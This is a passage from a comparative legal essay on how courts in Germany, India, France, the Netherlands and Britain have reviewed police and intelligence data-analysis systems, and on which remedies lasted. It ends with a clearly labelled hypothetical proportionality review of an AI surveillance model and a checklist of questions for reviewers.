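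Legislatures can lawfully leave some rules to the police. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court lets them delegate technical and organisational details to the administration, which must then set general criteria, document them and publish them (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023). The dispute is over what counts as a detail. If the police decide by regulation whether records on witnesses go into the analysis, they are deciding how serious their own intrusion is, and that seems too important to be a detail. Kurz and colleagues also object that the new text still leaves the choice of methods open, which was a main fault of the old one.

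GFF filed a second complaint against Hesse in June 2024, and it is still pending. In 2025 the Greens in Hesse's parliament brought a separate challenge in the state's constitutional court. Their application, *Normenkontrollantrag* (Kalscheuer and Harding, 2025), is directed partly at section 25a. The Greens had belonged to the governing coalition that passed the section's 2018 and 2023 versions.

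Bavaria's police use a Gotham-based platform called VeRA. According to GFF, they ran it for at least a year without a legal basis before the state added Article 61a to its police law. GFF challenged that article in July 2025, and the Constitutional Court has not yet ruled.

In October 2022 GFF filed a complaint against the provision behind North Rhine-Westphalia's own Gotham platform. The state amended the provision extensively in late 2025, while the case was pending, and in February 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint. The court did not approve the new text, because the complaint had challenged the old one. Anyone who objects to the new text has to start again, and the police can still use Gotham in the meantime. The first Hesse case took about four years, so a government can gain years by amending a law shortly before judgment, whether or not it intends to.

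Other states wanted the same software. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, counts almost three dozen earlier rulings on the information powers of German security agencies. He notes that the court again asked for repairs instead of rejecting the tool, and that a wave of new laws followed. The detectives' union BDK welcomed the judgment for defining the constitutional hurdles and urged interior ministers to legislate as fast as possible. The judgment probably made it easier for other states to adopt such software, because their drafters now knew what a lawful statute had to contain. Some states would have bought it anyway, since Bavaria had already chosen Palantir in 2022.

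The new laws make little use of the court's advice on limiting the intrusion. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find this hard to understand, since legislatures could limit the intrusion considerably by choosing which databases to include. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, criticizes an earlier step, in which police prepare for an analysis by merging records on suspects, victims and witnesses into one permanent pool. The laws set neither a threshold for putting someone in the pool nor a time limit for keeping them there, and he concludes that this alone makes the laws unconstitutional. His argument is strong, because a high threshold for running an analysis does not protect a witness whose file is already in the pool.

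### The federal bills of 2026

The federal police forces were also going to get a version of VeRA, but the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, cancelled the plan in 2023. The next government revived the idea of federal data analysis and, on 1 May 2026, sent the upper house a bill on digital police powers, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (Bundesregierung, 2026).

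Parts of the bill follow the 2023 judgment closely. The Federal Criminal Police Office could run an analysis only if specific facts point to a crime serious enough to justify phone tapping, or to a person who will commit such a crime within a foreseeable time and in a way that police can at least roughly describe. The bill bans a direct connection to the internet and to registers outside police work.

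The other limits are looser. Officers could still add data from the internet case by case, as well as the results of targeted queries, even automated ones, in other state registers. No judge would have to approve an analysis. The office's president could order it, as could any of its officials who is a fully qualified lawyer. The bill does require a court order before the office sends an image of someone's face to a company outside the EU for matching, so the drafters evidently thought a judge's approval practical in some cases.

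The bill is also more open to AI than the judgment might suggest. It would let the office train software, including self-learning systems, on personal data it already holds, unless the data came from especially intrusive measures. In response to the court's demand for special safeguards, the bill would require the office to prevent discriminatory algorithms from developing or being used, train staff and keep logs. It would also ban harmful decisions made by software alone. The clause on discriminatory algorithms sets no test for discrimination, so the office would decide for itself whether it had complied.

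A parallel bill would give prosecutors similar powers. Brüning's *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* (2026) criticises the bill's low thresholds and lack of judicial approval, and warns that the technology will increasingly help decide which patterns look suspicious. As of 20 October, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the federal analysis powers as planned.

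Legislation on live facial recognition moved faster. In July the Bundestag voted for a federal police law that allows it, as taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) reports, but the vote fell short of the required majority. The law passed on its second attempt on 25 September, and according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) the upper house approved it too.

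### Germany's intelligence services

On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed a reform of the intelligence services by 308 votes to 190. Part of it responded to the Constitutional Court, which had given the foreign intelligence service, the BND, until the end of 2026 to correct its rules on communications between Germany and other countries. The government also used the reform to add powers. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) reports that the domestic service may now use AI-supported data analysis and match faces against pictures on the internet. The government's main reason is increased activity by Russian, Chinese and Iranian spies.

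The Greens' Konstantin von Notz supported the rules for the BND but objected that the face matching had no meaningful threshold, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). He expects the coalition to have serious trouble in the Constitutional Court. The outcome is hard to predict because the court set its 2023 thresholds for police, and it lets intelligence services act on weaker grounds.

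He also praised the Independent Control Council, which is probably the most durable result of any judgment against a German intelligence service. Parliament created the council in 2021, after the court's 2020 ruling on the BND, and its members, who include former federal judges, approve the service's surveillance in advance. The 2021 law also set the volume cap the court had asked for, but at 30% of the transmission capacity of all the world's telecommunications networks, a level no agency seems likely to reach.

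### How Aadhaar returned to private business

India's government responded to the 2018 Aadhaar judgment within six months by issuing an emergency ordinance in March 2019. Parliament replaced the ordinance with the Aadhaar and Other Laws (Amendment) Act that July.

| What the court did in 2018 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Struck down use by companies under section 57 | The 2019 Act removed the section. Rules of January 2025 let companies apply to check customers' identities through Aadhaar. |
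| Struck down compulsory linking of bank accounts | The 2019 Act lets customers choose Aadhaar as proof of identity |
| Struck down compulsory linking of mobile numbers | Phone companies resumed voluntary Aadhaar checks in 2021. The Telecommunications Act 2023 provides for compulsory biometric identification of users. |
| Struck down security disclosures ordered by a joint secretary, and said a more senior official and preferably a judge should decide | The 2019 Act requires a secretary, a more senior official, but no judge |

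The 2025 rules let a company apply to check identities for broad purposes such as "ease of living" and better access to services. The company sends its proposal to the ministry responsible for its field, and the Aadhaar authority examines the proposal. The law forbids companies to refuse service to someone who declines the check. That is a real improvement on the position in 2018, if people know about it and the shop assistant accepts another document.

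The judges had objected to companies using Aadhaar based only on a contract, and to compulsion that no statute justified. The government can argue that it met these objections, because the new uses rest on a statute and mostly on consent. But the majority had also worried about companies exploiting people's biometrics commercially, and a statute does not remove that worry. A petition against the 2019 changes has been before the Supreme Court since that year, apparently without a ruling.

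In the security clause, the government raised the official's rank from joint secretary to secretary but did not add the judge the court had called for. It gave up no control, because both officials belong to the government. The call for a judge mattered more to someone in the schoolteacher's position than anything else the court said about Aadhaar, and it has had the least effect.

### France keeps its phone records

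France required companies to retain everyone's traffic and location data for a year, for ordinary policing as well as national security. The Court of Justice did not allow this in *La Quadrature du Net*, and the case returned to the Conseil d'État, which ruled on 21 April 2021.

The government asked the French judges to disregard the ruling, arguing that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. They refused, but reserved the right to set EU law aside if it ever failed to protect the constitution's security requirements. They found that the threat from terrorism, espionage and other dangers was serious enough to justify keeping everyone's data. They gave the government six months to repeal the rules that required retention for other purposes, and told it to reassess the threat at least once a year.

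In October 2021 the prime minister issued a decree ordering companies to keep the data for one year because of the threat, and the government renewed it in the following years. Phone companies therefore still hold a year of records on whom each customer called and where the customer was.

The Conseil d'État also gave police a way to use the records, reasoning that investigators of serious crime could order a company to preserve data quickly, including data it held only for national security. In April 2022, in a case from Ireland, the Court of Justice held that police cannot use records kept for national security to investigate crime, however serious. Three months later, France's highest criminal court nonetheless accepted the French approach to rapid preservation.

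France made a more substantial change. Its intelligence services need the prime minister's permission for surveillance, and an independent commission gives its opinion first. Because the prime minister could legally ignore that opinion, the Conseil d'État held that it was not the binding check EU law requires. Since July 2021, if the prime minister overrides the commission, the Conseil d'État must rule within 24 hours, and the surveillance normally cannot start until it has ruled. Prime ministers had in practice followed the commission, so the rule mostly protects against a future one who does not.

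The same law made the experimental automated scans for suspicious patterns of communication permanent and extended them to web addresses. In 2024 Parliament also allowed their use against foreign interference. The Court of Justice's conditions on such scans did not stop France from expanding them.

### What replaced SyRI

The Dutch government accepted the judgment against SyRI and stopped using the system. Two months after the judgment, it sent Parliament a different bill on data sharing, which critics called "Super SyRI". The Dutch data-protection authority advised the Senate in 2021 to reject the bill, but the Senate passed it in June 2024 and it took effect in March 2025.

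The Data Processing by Partnerships Act lets police, tax officials, councils and in some cases banks combine and analyse records on people. It covers four kinds of partnership between public bodies, which deal with financial crime, unexplained wealth, organised crime, and people with complex care and safety problems. It does not bring back SyRI's district-wide searches for benefit fraud.

SyRI ended, but its method carried on elsewhere under rules that meet several of the Hague court's criticisms. A partnership must publicly explain the logic of its analysis unless there is a good reason for secrecy, and it cannot take decisions by software alone. A committee advises on whether the processing is lawful, and auditors check the partnership regularly. However, the committee is part of the partnership and can only advise. The Hague judges had criticised SyRI's advisers on both points.

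### Britain after Big Brother Watch

When the Strasbourg court ruled against British bulk interception in 2021, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had already replaced the law the court condemned. Since 2018 a judge has had to approve each bulk warrant after the minister signs it, so the court's first objection, the lack of independent approval, no longer applied. Campaigners' earlier litigation had helped bring about that reform.

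The second objection was that analysts could search for a particular person without anyone checking in advance. The 2016 Act already required a separate warrant to read the content of messages from people known to be in Britain. In 2023 the government made an order requiring independent approval before analysts search bulk material for confidential journalistic material or sources. An ordinary search about someone abroad still needs no outside approval, so the schoolteacher's cousin in Dubai would gain little from the judgment.

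The Home Office lost twice in court over the safeguards in its immigration exemption from data-protection law. The Court of Appeal found the exemption unlawful in 2021 and gave ministers until 31 January 2022 to fix it. The court had asked for safeguards in legislation, but the new version promised a policy document instead. The High Court ruled against that version in March 2023, the Court of Appeal agreed that December, and a third version took effect in March 2024. The Home Office still has the exemption, but officials must now decide case by case, weigh the person's interests and usually tell that person when they use it. Campaigners won these changes because they could read the text of the exemption and were willing to sue again.

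### Which remedies lasted

A court that finds a violation can void the law at once, keep it in force until a deadline, interpret it narrowly so that it remains valid (reading down), or order the state to delete data.

In 2023 the German judges applied two of these remedies to nearly identical laws. They voided Hamburg's clause, which had not been used, and gave Hesse, whose police relied on the platform, a deadline to amend its law. The difference is easy to defend because a sudden stop can disrupt live investigations, but it favours governments that deploy a system before settling whether it is legal, as India did with Aadhaar.

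Deadlines reliably produce new statutes, but they work less well as a limit on the agency unless the judges attach conditions, as the German judges did for Hesse. The court also found North Rhine-Westphalia's rules on long-term observation with cameras unconstitutional. Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Long-term observations involving the taking and recording of images* (2025) reports that those rules stayed in force on the condition that police meet a higher threshold. Such conditions take effect immediately and require nothing from a parliament. They may be a court's most useful remedy for an AI system already in use, because judges can limit the data or require logs without knowing how the model works.

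Striking down a programme has a lasting effect mainly when the government no longer wants it. The Court of Justice annulled the EU's data retention directive in 2014, and the EU has never replaced it, but many national retention laws survived.

Reading down a statute takes effect immediately, but it relies on officials to apply a meaning that is not in the printed text. It also lets a government treat a narrow reading as a victory. Judges who want a safeguard are more likely to get it if they make the power depend on it than if they only recommend it. For example, the Aadhaar Act lacks the judge that the court recommended.

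Deletion is rare, and it is the remedy governments find hardest to undo. After Strasbourg's 2008 ruling in *S. and Marper*, Parliament passed a law in 2012 requiring police to destroy the DNA of most unconvicted people, and more than 1.7 million profiles were removed from the database. In the same year the High Court held that London's police were keeping custody photographs of unconvicted people unlawfully, but it gave the force time to change its policy instead of ordering deletion. In 2017 the government let people request deletion, and few did. Successive biometrics commissioners have complained that police still hold large numbers of these photographs in the collection that face-matching software now searches.

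The DNA law worked because it required destruction without anyone having to request it. A right that depends on a request would not help a claimant like the schoolteacher, who may not know that she is in a file.

The other lasting results are mostly institutions, such as Germany's control council and the judges who approve British bulk warrants. They keep working after the case is over and review new systems without anyone having to sue.

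### Counting the losses

*Proportionality in Action* (2020), edited by Mordechai Kremnitzer, Talya Steiner and Andrej Lang, is the best comparative study of how often states lose. It codes large samples of judgments from the highest courts of Canada, Germany, India, Israel, Poland and South Africa, and records how each measure fared at each stage of the test. Canadian judges typically stop a measure at the necessity stage, which they call minimal impairment, while German judges more often accept necessity and decide at the balancing stage, as they did with hessenDATA.

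The study covers all kinds of rights cases, so it gives no failure rate for surveillance. Such a rate would be hard to interpret because many surveillance measures fail the legality test before judges consider proportionality. A count of proportionality rulings could miss these cases or classify them separately.

A bigger problem is that nobody sues over a measure that a government never adopts. Suppose lawyers review 100 drafts of new surveillance powers and persuade ministers to drop 30. Parliament passes the other 70, campaigners challenge ten, and judges strike down four. The failure rate in court is 40%, and review has stopped 34 powers. If the lawyers had objected to nothing and judges had still struck down four of ten challenged powers, the failure rate would be the same, but review would have stopped only four.

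A count of court rulings would miss Germany's cancelled federal version of VeRA. Five months after the 2023 judgment, the interior ministry decided to rely on its own software instead. The judgment may have influenced the decision, but so may unease about depending on an American company, and the public record does not show how much each mattered. The 2026 bill shows that a dropped measure can return.

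Counting government defeats in court also treats them all alike. The rulings against Hesse and SyRI would each be recorded as one failed measure, although the police in Hesse still use their software and the Dutch ministry no longer uses SyRI.

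## A worked review of an exempt AI system

Judges usually stop at the first stage a government fails, so no real case shows the whole review applied to one AI system. An invented example can cover every stage.

Suppose the government has exempted a security agency from data-protection law, and the agency watches a city of 10 million residents. It links city camera footage, location records from everyone's phones, and benefit files. A self-learning model searches the linked records and flags residents who resemble people the agency has caught before. Officers question flagged residents without checking the flags first. A general statute tells the agency to gather intelligence on threats to security and public order. The agency keeps its detailed rules secret.

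The agency is looking for 1,000 people. The model finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, so it flags 950 people correctly and about 5,000 wrongly. About 16% of the flags are correct. One of the people wrongly flagged is a home-care worker who receives housing benefit and visits several blocks of flats late at night, often near a drug gang's phones.

Such systems may soon exist. Digitale Gesellschaft's *«Minority Report» in Zürich* (2026) announces a complaint to Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court against a cantonal police law. The campaign group says the law would let police use AI to combine sensitive data from different sources and infer probabilities about people.

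In the table, the strict court follows the more demanding rulings at each stage and the deferential court follows the more lenient ones, though real judges are rarely so consistent.

| Stage | Strict court | Deferential court |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable law | The constitution, plus EU law for the phone records | The constitution only |
| Access to court | Any resident can sue | The claimant needs proof |
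| Gravity | Very serious for all residents | Serious only for people whom officers question |
| Legality | Fails | Passes, narrowly |
| Suitability | Fails without a human check | Passes |
| Necessity and balance | Fails | Passes |
| Safeguards | Fails | Passes if officials review the searches |
| Remedy | Stops the system or limits it at once | Tells the agency to review its own rules |

### The findings and what would change them

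Both courts would hold, as in *Puttaswamy*, that the right to privacy binds the agency despite its exemption. If the city were in the EU, a strict court would also apply the Charter to the phone records, citing *Privacy International*, while a deferential court would treat the whole system as the state's own security work. The outcome would depend on whether the agency orders phone companies to hand over the records or intercepts the signals itself.

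Under *Zakharov*, anyone who carries a phone in the city could sue. A court that followed *Clapper* would require proof that the system had affected the claimant, and the care worker knows only that officers questioned her. She would have that proof if officers had to tell people when software had picked them out.

The Hesse judgment treats movement profiles, self-learning software and ratings of individuals as making an interference with rights more serious, and this system has all three. A strict court might also find that the system breaches the essence of the right to privacy, which EU law requires any limit to leave intact, however great the benefit. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that essence intact in the passenger records case partly because the records concerned only air travel, but the invented system covers where people go, whom they meet and what they live on.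 A deferential court would follow *Bridges*, call the effect on the 9,994,000 unflagged residents negligible, and weigh only the questioning. That would be harder to justify if the agency kept the linked records for months.

The system fails the legality test in a strict court. The Hesse judgment requires a statute to specify the data, the methods and the grounds for a flag, and no statute specifies any of these for this system. A deferential court might accept the general statute, as Britain's highest court accepted the search power in *Gillan*, although *Bridges* has made that harder. A published policy on whom the model may look for and who authorises its use would probably satisfy such a court. Judges in London upheld a policy of this kind for facial recognition in *Thompson and Carlo*.

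A deferential court would easily find the system suitable because about one flag in six is right. The rate was roughly the same in *Ligue des droits humains*, but the suitability of that system depended on a person checking each match. A strict court would therefore count the lack of this check against the agency, but would change its finding if reviewers rejected most wrong flags before officers questioned anyone.

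At the necessity stage, the claimant could propose searching only the 20,000 people in contact with known suspects. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 wanted people are among them. The model would find 570 and wrongly flag about 10 others. The error rate might be ten times higher because contacts of suspects resemble suspects. The agency would still wrongly flag about 100 people instead of 5,000.

A deferential court would reject this alternative because it finds 380 fewer people, and the Aadhaar majority required an alternative to be equally effective. A strict court would follow *Bank Mellat* and Chandrachud's dissent, and require the agency to show why missing those 380 people is unacceptable. That would depend on what they have done or are planning. If they are planning bombings, 5,000 needless interviews may be justified, but not if most of them have missed a court date. FRA's *CJEU Case C-817/19*,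 a summary by the EU's rights agency, reproduces the paragraph in which the Court of Justice held that fighting serious crime can justify a serious intrusion but fighting crime in general cannot.

A strict court applying *Big Brother Watch* would find the system's safeguards inadequate because no outsider approves the searches. A deferential court might accept review by a committee of officials, as India's Supreme Court did for phone tapping in 1996. The strict court's finding would change if an outside body could refuse a search and had seen the model's test results.

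The remedy depends on whether officers already rely on the system. If they do not, a strict court would probably void the power, as the German judges did with Hamburg's law. If they do, it would more likely set a deadline and impose conditions in the meantime, as the judges did with Hesse's. A deferential court might only tell the agency to review its own rules, as in *Anuradha Bhasin*.

### Changing one feature at a time

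Each row below changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. The figures depend on assumptions given in the text that follows.

| Change | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 5,000 | 16% | |
| Public statute with a list of serious offences | 380 | 5,000 | 7% | Secures legality in a deferential court only |
| Fixed criteria | 800 | 10,000 | 7% | Removes one of a strict court's objections |
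| Deletion of non-matches | 950 | 5,000 | 16% | Little, unless the linked records go too |
| Independent approval of each flag | 900 | 1,000 | 47% | Changes suitability and safeguards in a strict court |
| Bought commercial data | 285 | 3,000 | 9% | Helps the agency in a deferential court only |

A deferential court would welcome the list of offences because it shows whom the agency may look for. But suppose only 400 of the 1,000 people are wanted for offences on the list. The model would still search everyone, so it would make as many mistakes as before while finding fewer people. A strict court would still reject the system. Hesse's police law also referred to a list, the offences that justify phone tapping, and the Federal Constitutional Court found this inadequate because the law did not require an identifiable danger. Some listed offences were preparatory acts, which are punishable before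 anyone is at risk. Unless the statute also limits who is searched, the list does little to protect the people searched.

Fixed criteria make a larger difference to the care worker. An officer could tell her that she was flagged for late visits to particular buildings, and she could reply that she works there. Fixed criteria would also answer the objection to self-learning systems in *Ligue* and the Hesse judgment, provided the statute itself banned such systems, since the German judges did not accept software settings in place of a ban in the statute. The criteria might be less accurate, though. The table assumes that they find 80% of the wanted people and wrongly flag 0.1% of everyone else. A strict court would still object to a search of the whole city without an identifiable danger.

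The effect of deleting non-matches depends on what the agency deletes. It could erase 9,994,000 scores every night and still keep the camera footage, phone records and benefit files that produced them. Botta treats such a pool of data as a serious intrusion even before any analysis runs. Deleting the pool as well would make the intrusion much less serious, but the model could then no longer look for patterns that take weeks to appear. Neither kind of deletion would help the 5,000 people whom the model wrongly flags.

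An independent body could approve the whole system once a year, but that would leave every figure unchanged. Duroy and Scheinin (2026) describe a "proceduralisation of privacy" at the Strasbourg court in *National Security as Exception*, and annual approval would be a good example of it. The body could instead approve each flag before officers act on it. At 20 minutes a flag, this would take about 2,000 hours, a little over a year's work for one person. If the reviewer rejected four in five wrong flags and one in twenty correct ones, officers would question about 1,900 people instead of 5,950, and nearly half of them would be people the agency wanted. The body would have to be separate from the agency. In *Ligue*, the Court of Justice barred the unit that matches passenger records from also approving the disclosure of records older than six months.

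The agency would learn almost the same things if it bought data that others had collected. It could replace its three sources with phone location data from advertising companies, images from private cameras and credit histories, and would argue that anyone can buy these. A deferential court might agree and find no interference. In 2021 the US Defense Intelligence Agency took the view that *Carpenter* did not require a warrant for location data it had bought.

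A strict court would not, because the German judges treated the analysis itself as the intrusion and counted the failure to exclude data from private bodies against both police laws. In *Ligue*, the Court of Justice let governments compare passenger records only with official databases of wanted people and objects, and ruled out data mining in other databases. Commercial data might also work less well, since people hiding from the state try to stay out of it. The table is based on the assumption that commercial data covers six million residents but only 300 of the 1,000 wanted people. Buying does help the claimant in one way in the EU, because the seller is not exempt from data-protection law and she could complain about the seller.

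No single change in the table would get the system through review in a strict court, but a combination might. If the statute listed only grave offences, fixed the criteria, and excluded benefit files and the phone records of people under no suspicion, the Hesse judgment might allow searches before there was an identifiable danger. If each flag also needed independent approval, the agency would have a reasonable chance of winning.

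### Questions for the agency

A judge or inspector with access to the files could test the system with a dozen questions. The most useful template is the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) by the Technology Advisory Panel of Britain's IPCO, which covers an AI model from the first idea to the use of its results. The panel's older *Proportionality aide memoire* (2022) assumes that the agency has already made its case on necessity, but an outside reviewer should not assume this. The questions below begin with those a reviewer can settle from public documents.

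1. Which law permits the search? The exemption notice is no answer, and a statute that leaves the data and the methods to secret rules is a bad one.
2. What have the wanted people done? Be wary of "threats to public order", and of a list that has grown since the system started.
3. Whose records does the model search, and where did each come from? At the Hesse hearing, officials and regulators agreed that police were not labelling their data, and the ministry said that nobody in its case files was "uninvolved". An agency that answers like this cannot keep a burglary witness out of its searches.
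4. How many people did the last run search and flag, and how many flags were right? A single accuracy rate is a warning sign. The invented model is right about 99.95% of residents, but a model that flagged nobody would score 99.99%.
5. How does the agency know that the model finds 95% of the wanted people? A figure that comes only from the supplier is a warning sign.
6. Who receives the wrong flags? Suppose a fifth of residents claim benefits and the model wrongly flags them at three times the rate of others. They would receive 43% of the wrong flags, while the overall error rate stayed at 0.05%. The agency may reply that the model does not use ethnicity or religion, but *Ligue* also bars neutral criteria that put such groups at a particular disadvantage.
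7. What narrower search did the agency try, and what did it miss? "None" is the worst answer, and "the claimant has not suggested one" is not much better.
8. What happens between the flag and the questioning? Most flags are wrong, so a careful reviewer should reject most of them. One who confirms nearly all of them is not really checking.
9. Why did the model flag this person? The reviewer should pick the file at random. A score without reasons is a warning sign, and so is an explanation from a later version of the model.
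10. Who outside the agency can refuse a search, and when did they last do so? Approval for a year at a time should worry the reviewer, as should a body that has never refused anything or sent it back.
11. What remains after deletion? The agency may have erased the scores and kept the linked records, or erased the records and kept a model trained on them.
12. What result would make the agency switch the system off? An agency that cannot name one has probably never seriously tested whether the system works.
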